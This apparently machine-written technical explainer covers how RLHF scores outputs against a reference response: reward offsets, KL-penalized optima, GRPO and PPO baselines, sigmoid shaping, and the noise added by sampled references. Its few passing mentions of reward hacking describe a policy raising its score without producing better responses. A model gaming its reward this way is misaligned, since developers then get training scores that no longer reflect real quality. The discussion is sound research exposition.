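# Choosing the reference response when language model outputs are scored relative to one

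## Why a reward needs a reference response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. In its common form, people compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they like better. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. The difference between two scores for the same prompt measures how much better one answer is than the other, but a single score has no fixed meaning on its own. Many training methods therefore score each answer against a second answer to the same prompt, called the reference response. The choice of reference response affects the training objective, how noisy the scores are, and whether scores can be compared across prompts.

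### From comparisons to a reward

The pipeline has changed little since *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them by supervised learning, using roughly 13,000 prompts. This produced the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking, which is 36 pairs for a ranking of nine. Finally, OpenAI trained the SFT model further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses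 for each prompt.

What connects a ranking to a number is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has some underlying reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To train the reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over pairs in which people preferred y_w to y_l. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

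The policy then trains on an objective with two parts:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_SFT(· | x)).

The average is over prompts x and responses y that the policy π generates. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the SFT model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. If the penalty is too weak, the usual result is reward hacking, where the score rises but the responses don't improve.

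### The missing zero

Now take any function C(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every reward:

(r(x, y₁) + C(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + C(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding a prompt offset C(x) to a reward r doesn't change the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The predicted preference therefore stays the same, and we cannot distinguish r from r + C with any amount of comparison data. Rafailov and colleagues put all rewards that differ only by such an offset into one equivalence class, and they treat the problem as well known.

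Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a question about the capital of Australia 6 and 4, and two eulogies written for another prompt 1 and −1. The gap is 2 on both prompts, so the model predicts in each case that people will prefer the higher-scored response 88% of the time. But the scores don't show whether the worse answer about the capital, at 4, is a better piece of work than the better eulogy, at 1, because shifting every score on one prompt by the same amount leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Subtracting 5 from both scores on the capital prompt makes them identical to the eulogy scores, and subtracting 10 instead puts them below both eulogies.

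The offset raises or lowers the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally, so it doesn't affect which response scores highest or change the optimum of the plain KL-penalized objective. It matters when a training method transforms the rewards nonlinearly. For example, a sigmoid turns the raw rewards above into 0.998 and 0.982 for the answers about the capital, and 0.73 and 0.27 for the eulogies. The gap between the eulogies is now about 30 times the gap between the answers about the capital, even though the predicted preference was equally strong in both pairs.

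Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any non-linear transformation of the reward is sensitive to the offset, so one fixed zero for all prompts has no meaning. When they trained for helpfulness on the logarithm of the sigmoid of the raw reward, which in effect uses a raw reward of 0 as the zero point for every prompt, the results were worse than when they trained on the raw reward itself.

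Correcting every score by the same amount doesn't remove the gap between prompts. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores by one constant so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. This changes the scores for the capital prompt and the eulogy prompt equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

In practice, the offset seems to be less arbitrary than the formula allows. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and averaged the rewards for each set of 32. They then fitted a linear model to predict that average from a numerical embedding of the prompt alone. With one of their reward models, the prediction explained between 46% and 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on the language model. It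 would have explained much less if the offsets were random numbers. They tentatively suggest that training on many prompts with only a few responses each may push a reward model towards a single scale.

A reward model that gave every eulogy a low score would be perfectly predictable, but those scores wouldn't be informative about quality. For better evidence, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, checked reward levels against human ratings. They used each of six reward models to select the top 30% from a pool of responses to 378 different prompts. When they first subtracted each prompt's average reward on a set of reference responses, the selected responses had lower human ratings than those selected by raw reward. This held for all six models, with drops of 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the raw reward level did contain some information about quality, at least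 for that use, and subtracting a reference removed some of it.

Training on pairs lets all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount, but other training data can remove this freedom. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 chat responses, each labeled from 1 to 4 for how satisfied the user seemed. Shifting all the scores for one prompt would worsen the fit to these labels, so the data determine the level of the scores. Most reward models still learn from pairs, so their zero point has to be set another way.

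### Scoring against a reference

The common remedy is to pick a number b(x) for each prompt, the reference reward, and to train on

score(x, y) = f(r(x, y) − b(x)).

If b(x) is the reward of an actual response to the same prompt, it contains the same offset C(x) as r(x, y), so C(x) cancels in the difference r(x, y) − b(x), called the centered reward. The average or a quantile of several such rewards also works, since each contains C(x). The shaping function f can leave the centered reward unchanged or transform it nonlinearly. Wang and colleagues use the log-sigmoid, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the sigmoid in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*.

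With the sigmoid and a single reference response, the score is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability that the output beats the reference, so 0.5 means an even match. If the reference response scores 5 on the capital prompt and 0 on the eulogy prompt, the centered rewards are 1 and −1 on both prompts. The sigmoid turns these into 0.73 and 0.27, so the thirtyfold distortion disappears.

Some systems replace r(x, y) with a pairwise judge, a model that picks the better of two responses. There is no offset to cancel, but the reference response is now the opponent, so it still determines what counts as a win. In long-form writing, *Writing-RL* (2025) uses a judge to compare each output with a high-quality reference text. Such judges tend to favor whichever text comes first, and *Writing-RL* deliberately puts the policy's text second, which makes the reference a little harder to beat than its quality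 alone would. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes training for helpfulness against reference responses, which it calls anchor responses. Reflection's in-house ratings rose after it switched to stronger judges and anchor responses, but both changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the anchors.

Several kinds of response can serve as the reference:

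- One sample from the SFT model sets the bar at the place where the policy started, and Fu and colleagues report that a single one is enough for their method.
- Several samples from the SFT model allow a summary such as their average or a chosen quantile; Wang and colleagues estimate the 85th percentile from 64 samples per prompt when they train for helpfulness.
- A stronger model's answer sets a bar that the policy may seldom clear early in training.
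- The response that people preferred in the comparison dataset is already on file, and *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic dialogue, reuses such responses as opponents.
- The current policy's own samples set a bar that rises as the policy improves, as in the win rates that *MatrixReward* (2026) describes, where each response plays against the others in its group.

A hand-written reference response can work in narrow cases. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that", since a polite refusal is about as harmless as an answer needs to be, but there is no such stock answer for helpfulness.

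### Reference policies and correct answers

A reference response is different from the reference policy, which is the model inside the KL penalty. The reference policy is a distribution over responses, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, though *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also allows the pretrained model from before fine-tuning. The penalty keeps the trained policy's probabilities close to those of the reference policy, whereas a reference response provides a score to subtract from the reward or a response to compare against. The two are easy to confuse because developers often sample the reference response from the SFT model, which is usually also the reference policy. They can also come from different models. *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, as subtracting from each reward the average reward of a group of the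 policy's own recent responses, while a separate KL term penalizes distance from a fixed reference policy.

In mathematics and factual questions, a "reference answer" usually means the correct one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge that receives the question, the reference answer and a response, and returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. When Reflection trains Beam on factual questions, a judge similarly compares the final answer with a verified one and gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A response can match the correct answer but can't improve on it, and the score needs no other baseline. Essays and advice have no correct answer to check against, so responses have to be scored by comparing them with another response.

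### Bias, variance and comparability

We call a score biased when it rewards something other than the intended target. Suppose the developers want responses that are better than what the SFT model typically writes, but they score outputs by the sigmoid of the margin over a much stronger model's answer. Most outputs fall far short of that answer and score close to zero, so an output that clearly improves on the SFT model's typical answer scores hardly higher than one that doesn't. Nearly all the reward goes to the rare output that comes close to the stronger model, which may be a fine thing to train for but isn't what the developers intended.

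Variance here means the noise that the reference adds. An output with reward 1 gets a centered reward of 1.5 if the sampled reference scores −0.5, but if the next sample scores 1.5, the same output gets −0.5 and counts as a loss. A stored reference avoids resampling, but if it is unusually bad for its prompt, the same bad reference is used every time the prompt comes up.

A similar tradeoff arises one step earlier, in learning the reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models the observed reward as a learnable part plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. Fitting reward differences between responses to the same prompt removes the bias that term causes, but can raise the variance of the estimate. In the paper's linear models, neither this approach nor fitting individual rewards is always better.

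Comparability means that equal scores on two prompts mean the same thing. Cancelling C(x) is necessary for this but not sufficient. Suppose the SFT model nearly always names capitals correctly but writes dreadful eulogies. A response that scores one point above the SFT model's is then excellent on the capital prompt but may still be poor on the eulogy prompt. The two scores are comparable in a narrower sense, since both responses beat the same model's by the same margin, and whether that is enough depends on the use. Quantile scores, which measure the share of reference samples that an output beats, are comparable in a different sense.

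Of these standards, only bias depends on what the score is for, so each candidate reference needs a stated target before we can call it biased. For example, if the target is to beat the SFT model's average response, a reference at the 85th percentile of its samples is too high, while the average is too low if the target is to match the model's best response. For their target, Wang and colleagues define a good response as one that people would prefer to the reference. Under that definition the reference can't be biased, but we can still ask whether the definition is worth training for.

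## What the reference can change and what it cannot

If a training method only subtracts the reference reward, the choice of reference doesn't change what the policy is trained towards. It only changes how noisy the training is. The argument has three premises:

1. The reference reward b(x) doesn't depend on the output that the method is scoring.
2. The method subtracts b(x) and does nothing else to the reward.
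3. The method never ranks or selects outputs to one prompt against outputs to another.

Under these premises, the choice of b(x) changes neither the optimum of the KL-penalized objective nor the average training update. Many practical methods violate at least one premise, and then the reference can affect the target.

### The same optimum

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

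J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_SFT(y))].

Now define a distribution that reweights the SFT model's responses by their exponentiated rewards:

π*(y) = π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_SFT(y)) + β log Z, and putting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

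A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimum. Replacing r(y) with r(y) − b multiplies every exponential, and therefore Z, by exp(−b/β), so π* does not change. J falls by b for every policy. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that rewards differing only by an offset that depends only on the prompt have the same optimal policy.

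For example, suppose the two answers about the capital have rewards 6 and 4, the SFT model is equally likely to give either, and β is 1. The optimal policy chooses the better answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the worse one, or 88% of the time. Subtracting a reference reward of 5 changes the rewards to 1 and −1, but the ratio is still e².

### The same average update

Training approaches the optimum in small steps, each based on a few sampled responses. The trainer multiplies each response's reward by ∇log π(y), the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, and averages the results. Subtracting b adds −b times the average of ∇log π(y), and that average is zero:

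Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

We can take b outside the sum only if b doesn't depend on y. But b can still be random. For example, it can be the reward of a new SFT response that the trainer samples independently of y.

The noise around this average does depend on b. Suppose the policy picks each answer about the capital half the time, and a single parameter raises the log-odds of the better one. Then ∇log π(y) is ½ for the better answer and −½ for the worse one. With raw rewards of 6 and 4, the update is 3 if the trainer samples the better answer and −2 if it samples the worse one. The average is the correct value, ½, but half of the samples push the policy the wrong way. With b = 5, the update is ½ every time. With b = 10, it is −2 or 3, as noisy as with no reference. If b is the reward of a second answer sampled from the same policy, the update is 0 or 1.

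Statisticians call the subtracted term a control variate, which is a quantity whose average is known to be zero and whose random errors partly cancel those of the estimate. Reinforcement learning researchers call b a baseline. A good baseline is near the average reward of the policy's own outputs, which is 5 in the example. The SFT model's average reward is close to the policy's early in training but falls below it as the policy improves.

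In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) use the policy's own average reward as the baseline. The gradient then becomes an average of (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ∇log π(y₁) over pairs of sampled responses, so one extra sample is enough for an unbiased update. Rafailov and colleagues point to a different baseline, the β log Z left over in the derivation above. Leaving it out doesn't change the optimum, but they warn that doing so could make the gradient very noisy. Some earlier projects subtracted the reward of a human-written completion, which Rafailov and colleagues regard as essentially a one-sample estimate of β log Z.

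All of this holds for a plain gradient step. PPO also limits how far each update can move a response's probability, and the limit depends on whether the response did better or worse than the baseline b. Changing b can change which side of the baseline a response falls on, so with PPO the average update stays only approximately the same.

### Group averages cancel a shared reference

GRPO samples a group of G outputs to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward r̄ from each. If the trainer has already subtracted a reference reward from all of them, the result is

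(r_i − b) − (r̄ − b) = r_i − r̄.

Subtracting the reference's reward b from every reward in a group doesn't change GRPO's advantages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels b, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which doesn't depend on b. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the same cancellation for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, and their simulated updates with baselines of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 match. So a developer who samples reference responses and only subtracts their rewards before GRPO gets no benefit from the extra compute.

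The reference reward cancels only if all outputs in the group share it. If each output has its own freshly sampled reference, the differences between the reference rewards add only noise to the update.

Bay and Yearick show that using the group mean as the baseline is harmless, although it includes the reward of the output being scored and so appears to break the first premise. The difference r_i − r̄ equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between r_i and the average reward of the other outputs. With eight outputs, the update is therefore 7/8 as large as it would be with that average as the baseline, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this.

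*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) explains that GRPO's update can differ from the gradient of the average reward when an output's reward depends on the rest of its group. Suppose each output's reward is its win rate against the other outputs in the group. Every win is another output's loss, so the average win rate is always one half and no change to the policy can raise it. The true gradient is therefore zero, but GRPO still produces an update because it treats the opponents as fixed. Developers probably want this update, since it teaches the policy to beat its current self. GRPO can also produce no update when the true gradient isn't zero. If all members of a group receive the same reward, for example because at least one of them solved the problem, subtracting the mean leaves every member with zero.

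### What a critic absorbs

PPO normally uses a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. The trainer uses these predictions as a baseline. If all rewards for a prompt and the critic's predictions for it rise by C(x), the policy's update doesn't change. With a fully trained critic, subtracting a reference reward is therefore redundant.

But the critic has to learn the offset first. Wu and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt offset can give different PPO updates on the same batch if the critic starts from the same parameters in both cases. The updates would be equal only if the two critics differed by exactly that offset, but they start out identical.

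The critic may learn the offsets slowly because every prompt can have a different one and the critic rarely sees the same prompt twice. For example, Fu and colleagues train for a single epoch in their main comparison. The critic therefore has to infer the offset from the prompt's text, and the embedding results of Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that it can infer a good part. The rest adds noise to the policy's updates until the critic learns it, whereas a reference reward removes the offset as soon as training starts.

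The critic's starting point matters too. Fu and colleagues initialize it as a copy of the reward model, so it probably predicts the raw rewards roughly, including their offsets, before training begins. Centering could even make its predictions less accurate at first, because they would still include the offsets that centering removed from the rewards.

### Nonlinear shaping

With a shaping function f, the optimal policy is proportional to π_SFT(y) exp(f(r(y) − b)/β). Unless f is a straight line, b no longer cancels, because it determines which part of the curve the outputs fall on. A better output gets a noticeably higher shaped reward than a worse one where the curve is steep, but nearly the same shaped reward where it is flat.

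If u is the centered reward r − b, the log-sigmoid has slope σ(−u) and the sigmoid has slope σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). We can also express a slope as a change in the KL penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Where f has slope s, training therefore acts roughly like training on the raw reward with a KL weight of β/s.

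| Centered reward u | Log-sigmoid slope | Equivalent KL weight | Sigmoid slope | Equivalent KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 1.02β | 0.018 | 57β |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.1β | 0.105 | 9.5β |
| 0 | 0.500 | 2β | 0.250 | 4β |
| 2 | 0.119 | 8.4β | 0.105 | 9.5β |
| 4 | 0.018 | 56β | 0.018 | 57β |

If the reference is far too high, u is very negative for nearly all outputs. The log-sigmoid is then almost equal to u, so the method in effect trains on the raw reward minus a constant. This loses the benefit of the shaping but does no other harm. The sigmoid, by contrast, is nearly flat there, so the policy learns very little from those prompts. If the reference is far too low, both functions are nearly flat. The table also fits the work of Wang and colleagues, who needed a smaller KL weight with the log-sigmoid than with the raw reward to move the policy equally far from the SFT model.

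Saturation on the winning side can be useful. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) argues that a shrinking signal prevents the policy from over-optimizing prompts on which it already clearly beats the reference. It's hard to make the same case for the losing side, where the policy has most to improve.

One of the curves that Fu and colleagues tested is the sigmoid of 3(u − 3), which is steeper than the ordinary sigmoid and shifted as if every reference response scored three points higher. Outputs start around u = 0, where this curve's slope is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid. With this curve, win rates were lower early in training, and the policy later began to hack the reward. The shift can explain the slow start, but the later hacking may have more to do with the steepness.

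GRPO undoes part of the shaping when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If f is nearly straight over the range of a group's rewards, its slope cancels because it multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation. When all outputs score far below the reference, σ(r − b) is close to exp(r) · exp(−b), and the factor exp(−b) cancels in the same way. For example, if three outputs have rewards 1, 2 and 3, GRPO turns the raw rewards into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With the sigmoid, it gives −1.00, −0.36 and 1.37 whether the reference reward is 8 or 10. So under GRPO, a sigmoid reward can still train the policy against a reference that is much too strong, unless the standard deviation of the sigmoid rewards is so small that the constant implementations add to the denominator outweighs it.

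This may be one reason Fu and colleagues found that their centered sigmoid made less difference under GRPO than under PPO and A2C, which both use a critic. They take the result as support for their view that much of the benefit comes from making the critic more stable, since GRPO has no critic. Both explanations could be true.

### Judges, rescaling and selection

With a pairwise judge, as in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, an output's reward is the judge's probability that it beats a fixed anchor answer. If the judge followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the log-odds of that probability would equal r(x, y) − b(x), so training on the log-odds would subtract the same amount from the reward of every output for a prompt and leave their ranking unchanged. But a judge that reads both texts together doesn't have to follow the model. It may favor the output that gets a fact right when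 the anchor gets it wrong, and the livelier output when the anchor is correct but dull. A different anchor can therefore change which of two outputs gets the higher reward.

The same paper warns against giving the critic the anchor as input, arguing that the policy's updates would then deviate from the best direction. It's not clear why this would happen with a plain policy gradient. The anchor is fixed before the policy generates anything, so a critic that takes it as input is still a valid baseline.

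Rescaling after subtraction changes the target in another way. If the trainer divides the centered reward by a number s(x) that varies from prompt to prompt, b(x) still cancels, but each prompt has its own KL weight, β · s(x). Matrenok and colleagues rescale this way to train for at least one success in k attempts, multiplying a right-or-wrong reward by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate at the optimum. For k = 4, the factor is 2.9 on a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.004 on one with 90%, so the reward affects training almost entirely through hard prompts.

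GRPO's division by the standard deviation also shifts the weight between prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards in large groups, Bay and Yearick describe the division as changing what training raises from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p. A small improvement in p then has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time. On a dataset of 215,608 math problems, they calculate that the division raises the share of the gradient that goes to prompts with extreme success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%.

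Some methods instead divide by a single standard deviation across all prompts, which changes the KL weight equally for each. The reference matters here because subtracting it first usually removes some of the spread between prompt offsets, which makes the overall standard deviation smaller. The rescaled rewards are then larger, and the KL penalty is relatively weaker.

The third premise fails when developers pool outputs from many prompts and keep the best. Subtracting b(x) preserves the order of responses to each prompt but can change which prompts the selected responses come from. In the selection test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, centering replaced between 23% and 50% of the 454 selected responses, depending on the reward model. If developers kept only outputs with a positive centered reward, the reference would matter even within a single prompt, because b(x) would determine how many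 of its outputs they kept.

Some methods discard groups in which every output is right or every output is wrong, which does not change the direction of the average reward gradient. It does bias the baseline in the remaining groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the average baseline in those groups is too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones. With eight outputs and a true success rate of 10%, for example, the average success rate in the remaining groups is about 18%, so each correct answer gets less credit than it should, on average. But a discarded group would have contributed nothing to the gradient, since all its centered rewards are zero. If the trainer replaces discarded groups with new randomly chosen prompts, the average gradient only becomes larger.

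### Tests of the argument

Wang and colleagues tested centering and the log-sigmoid separately and together in 2024. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for helpfulness with PPO, using a range of KL weights. Centering alone gave the same results as the raw reward, the log-sigmoid alone did worse, and only the combination did better.

They explain the centering result with the argument above. They think the log-sigmoid alone failed because a fixed zero may be far too high on one prompt, where the transformation has no effect, and far too low on another, where the reward saturates before the policy has learned much.

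The theory predicts the null result for centering, but the result tests only part of the theory. Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, which they found sufficient for convergence, while less noise should mainly make training faster or more stable before convergence. They also used PPO, whose critic may already have absorbed most of the offsets. Centering could still help in a short run, or in one with a poor critic. This could reconcile their result with that of Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024). *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* reports that subtracting the rewards of baseline responses improved PPO substantially. Because the method only subtracts, this gain can't come from a different optimum.

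Later experiments support the claim about nonlinear shaping more directly. Fu and colleagues compared sigmoid-like functions with and without centering, and the centered versions consistently had higher win rates. A sigmoid of the raw reward did much worse than one centered on even a single reference response. However, their comparison with seven other methods for reducing reward hacking doesn't include subtraction alone, so it doesn't repeat the other half of the 2024 test.

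Wu and colleagues compared PPO with their own algorithm, which trains on reward differences between pairs of responses, so prompt offsets don't affect it. GPT-4 rated the new algorithm's responses above PPO's in 57% of comparisons. But the algorithm also has no critic and limits its updates differently, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from removing the offsets. A cleaner test would add a different random constant to the rewards for each prompt and then train PPO with and without centering.

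## One sample from the SFT model, or the average of several

The simplest reference is a response from the SFT model to the same prompt. A positive centered reward means that the policy's response scored higher than the SFT model's, so training rewards improvement over the SFT model. These references need no human labels. Since the policy begins as a copy of the SFT model, centered rewards start around zero.

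"Better than the SFT model" can mean better than its average reward or better than most of its responses. Suppose the SFT model answers a prompt decently nine times out of ten, with a reward of 1, and writes gibberish the tenth time, with a reward of −9. Its average reward is 0, so a response with a reward of 0.5 beats the average but scores lower than nine in ten of the model's own responses. This difference affects what the policy is trained towards if the method applies a sigmoid to the difference in rewards, but not if it only subtracts the reference's reward.

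### How much noise a reference adds

Let σ² be the variance of rewards among the SFT model's responses to one prompt, and τ² the variance of the average reward from prompt to prompt. τ² includes both the arbitrary prompt offsets and real differences in how well the model does. Early in training, the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the SFT model's, so raw scores have variance τ² + σ². Subtracting the average reward of k SFT samples removes the prompt's own average and with it τ², but adds the sampling error of the k references, which has variance σ²/k. The centered rewards have variance

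σ² + σ²/k.

Centering therefore reduces the variance only if τ² > σ²/k.

| Reference reward | Variance of the scores | Centering helps if τ² exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | σ² + τ² | – |
| One sample | 2σ² | σ² |
| Average of 5 | 1.2σ² | 0.2σ² |
| Average of 64 | 1.016σ² | 0.016σ² |

With a single sample, centering adds noise unless scores vary more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt. Averaging five samples removes most of that problem. Going from 5 to 64 samples lowers the variance by only another 15%, for almost thirteen times as much sampling.

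These variances translate into noise in the policy's updates if the length of ∇log π(y) is unrelated to the reward, which is roughly what people assume in practice. The comparison also assumes that the trainer has already subtracted the same constant from every reward so that they average zero. This step has no downside, and skipping it would make the raw rewards look worse than necessary.

A critic already predicts part of the difference between prompts, so only the part of τ² that it misses counts. In the experiments of Hasanaliyev and colleagues, a linear model explained about half the variance in prompt averages. If a critic did equally well, it would halve the effective τ², and break-even would take twice as many samples.

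*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) tests whether a separate baseline for each prompt is worth the extra responses per prompt. It compares two ways of using 128 responses per update to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. One run used 128 prompts with one response each and subtracted the batch's average reward. The other used 32 prompts with four responses each and subtracted each prompt's average. The run with the batch average was ahead by 0.43 percentage points over 30 evaluations on competition problems, but behind by 0.22 over the last seven. The rewards were for right or wrong answers, which have no arbitrary offset. With a learned reward model, τ² is probably larger, so centering has more to remove.

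Developers don't have to choose between the two averages. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, show that the best baseline is a mixture. Adapted to k SFT samples and a large batch, their formula puts this weight on the batch average:

w = (σ²/k) / (σ²/k + τ²).

The rest of the weight goes on the prompt's own average. With one sample and τ² = σ², the mixture is half and half, and the variance is 1.5σ², compared with 2σ² for either average alone. The idea goes back to Charles Stein and Willard James, who showed around 1960 that pulling several estimated averages towards their common average reduces the total error. Zeng and colleagues trained on 64 mathematics questions at a time with four responses to each, and the mixture beat the usual prompt average across several models and benchmarks. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein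 Shrinkage* (Yu, Kothawade and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weight for training an image generator's sampling schedule.

Both variances are easy to estimate from a few hundred prompts with several responses each. The average variance within prompts estimates σ². The variance of the prompt averages estimates τ² plus sampling noise of σ²/k, which Yu and colleagues subtract.

A mixture is suitable only for methods that subtract the reference score and don't transform the result. It leaves a fraction w of each prompt's offset in the score. This is harmless in a plain gradient step, but if the score then passes through a sigmoid, the remaining offset shifts where the outputs fall on the curve.

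### A single sample is a random bar

If we rank a new SFT response by reward among all the responses the SFT model might write to the same prompt, its rank is uniformly random. To see why, let F(r) be the share of SFT responses with reward at most r, and assume that ties are negligible. A sampled reference with reward r_ref falls in the lowest fraction t of responses with probability t, so F(r_ref) is uniform between 0 and 1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) builds a training method on this fact.

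If a developer uses one sample per prompt, the reference reward will fall in the bottom tenth of the SFT model's rewards on a tenth of the prompts, and in the top tenth on another tenth. Suppose rewards within a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A response with the average reward then gets a sigmoid score of 0.96 against a reference at the 5th percentile, and 0.04 against one at the 95th. Averaging even a few samples makes the reference less variable. The average of five rewards falls between the SFT model's 25th and 75th percentiles 87% of the time, compared with half the time for a single reward.

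### Averaging before or after the sigmoid

With several references and a sigmoid, there are two natural formulas:

σ(r − average of r_ref) and average of σ(r − r_ref).

Averaging the rewards before applying the sigmoid and averaging the sigmoids give the same score for a single reference, but the scores can differ a lot for several. Suppose four references have a reward of 0 and a fifth, disastrous one has −20. Their average is −4, so an output with reward 0 scores σ(4) = 0.98 if we average the rewards first, although it only ties with four of the five. If we average the sigmoids instead, it scores 0.5 against each of the four and almost 1 against the fifth, for an average of 0.6.

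Comparing the output with each of k SFT samples and then averaging the results estimates the output's win rate against the SFT model. The expected value of this estimate is the same for every k, so more samples only make it less noisy. Averaging the samples' scores before the comparison instead measures the output against a hypothetical response of average quality. The expected score then depends on k, so changing the number of samples changes the quantity being estimated as well as the noise.

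Averaging afterwards also gives a gentler curve on prompts where the SFT model's responses vary a lot. With a standard deviation of 2 and many references, an output 4 points above the SFT average scores 0.98 if we average first but 0.93 if we average afterwards, which leaves more room for the score to rise.

### Stored and fresh references

Developers can sample the references once, before training, and store their rewards, or sample new ones each time a prompt comes up. Storing the rewards takes less compute, and the SFT model doesn't have to run during training.

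A stored reference response has the same error every time its prompt comes up in training, whereas a freshly sampled one has a new error each time. If the stored response happens to score two points above the SFT model's average, every output for that prompt scores two points too low for the whole run. This matters less when the method only subtracts the reference's reward, because the stored reward, like any baseline, doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction. In a single update, its error also adds no more noise than a fresh error of the same size.

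With a sigmoid, a stored reference fixes which part of the curve a prompt's outputs fall on for the whole run. If that reference is unusually good, the prompt gives a weak signal in every epoch. If a new reference is sampled each time the prompt comes up, some will be better than others, and the average score over many samples will approach the true win rate. In a run of one epoch, most prompts come up only once, so the two approaches are nearly the same.

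*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how many stored samples a method needs when it has no critic or group average. Before training, the method uses N responses from the starting model to estimate β log Z, the quantity from the derivation in the previous section. It then samples one new response per prompt and fits the policy by least squares. For the first gradient step on freshly sampled responses, the average update is the same as that of the KL-penalized objective, so errors in the stored value again add only noise. On competition mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as N increased from 1 and began to level off at 8.

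### Contrastive rewards

Shen and colleagues call the subtracted term a contrastive reward. They fine-tuned Llama 7B, sampled k responses to every training prompt, and stored the reward model's scores. During PPO, they subtracted the average of a prompt's k scores from the reward for each output. To compare the result with ordinary PPO, they showed GPT-4 both models' responses in both orders. Three people judged the cases where GPT-4 chose a tie or its answer changed with the order.

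The table gives the net win rate over PPO, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The last column is the share of wins according to UltraRM, a separate reward model, on the helpfulness and harmlessness data combined.

| Stored samples | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries | UltraRM wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.9 | +15.7 | +3.0 | 49.2% |
| 3 | +14.7 | +11.7 | +15.0 | 52.4% |
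| 5 | +18.5 | +17.7 | +28.0 | 54.4% |

On helpfulness and summaries, one sample brought almost no gain but more samples brought a clear gain, as we would expect from the variance formula if τ² is close to σ². The harmlessness results don't follow this pattern.

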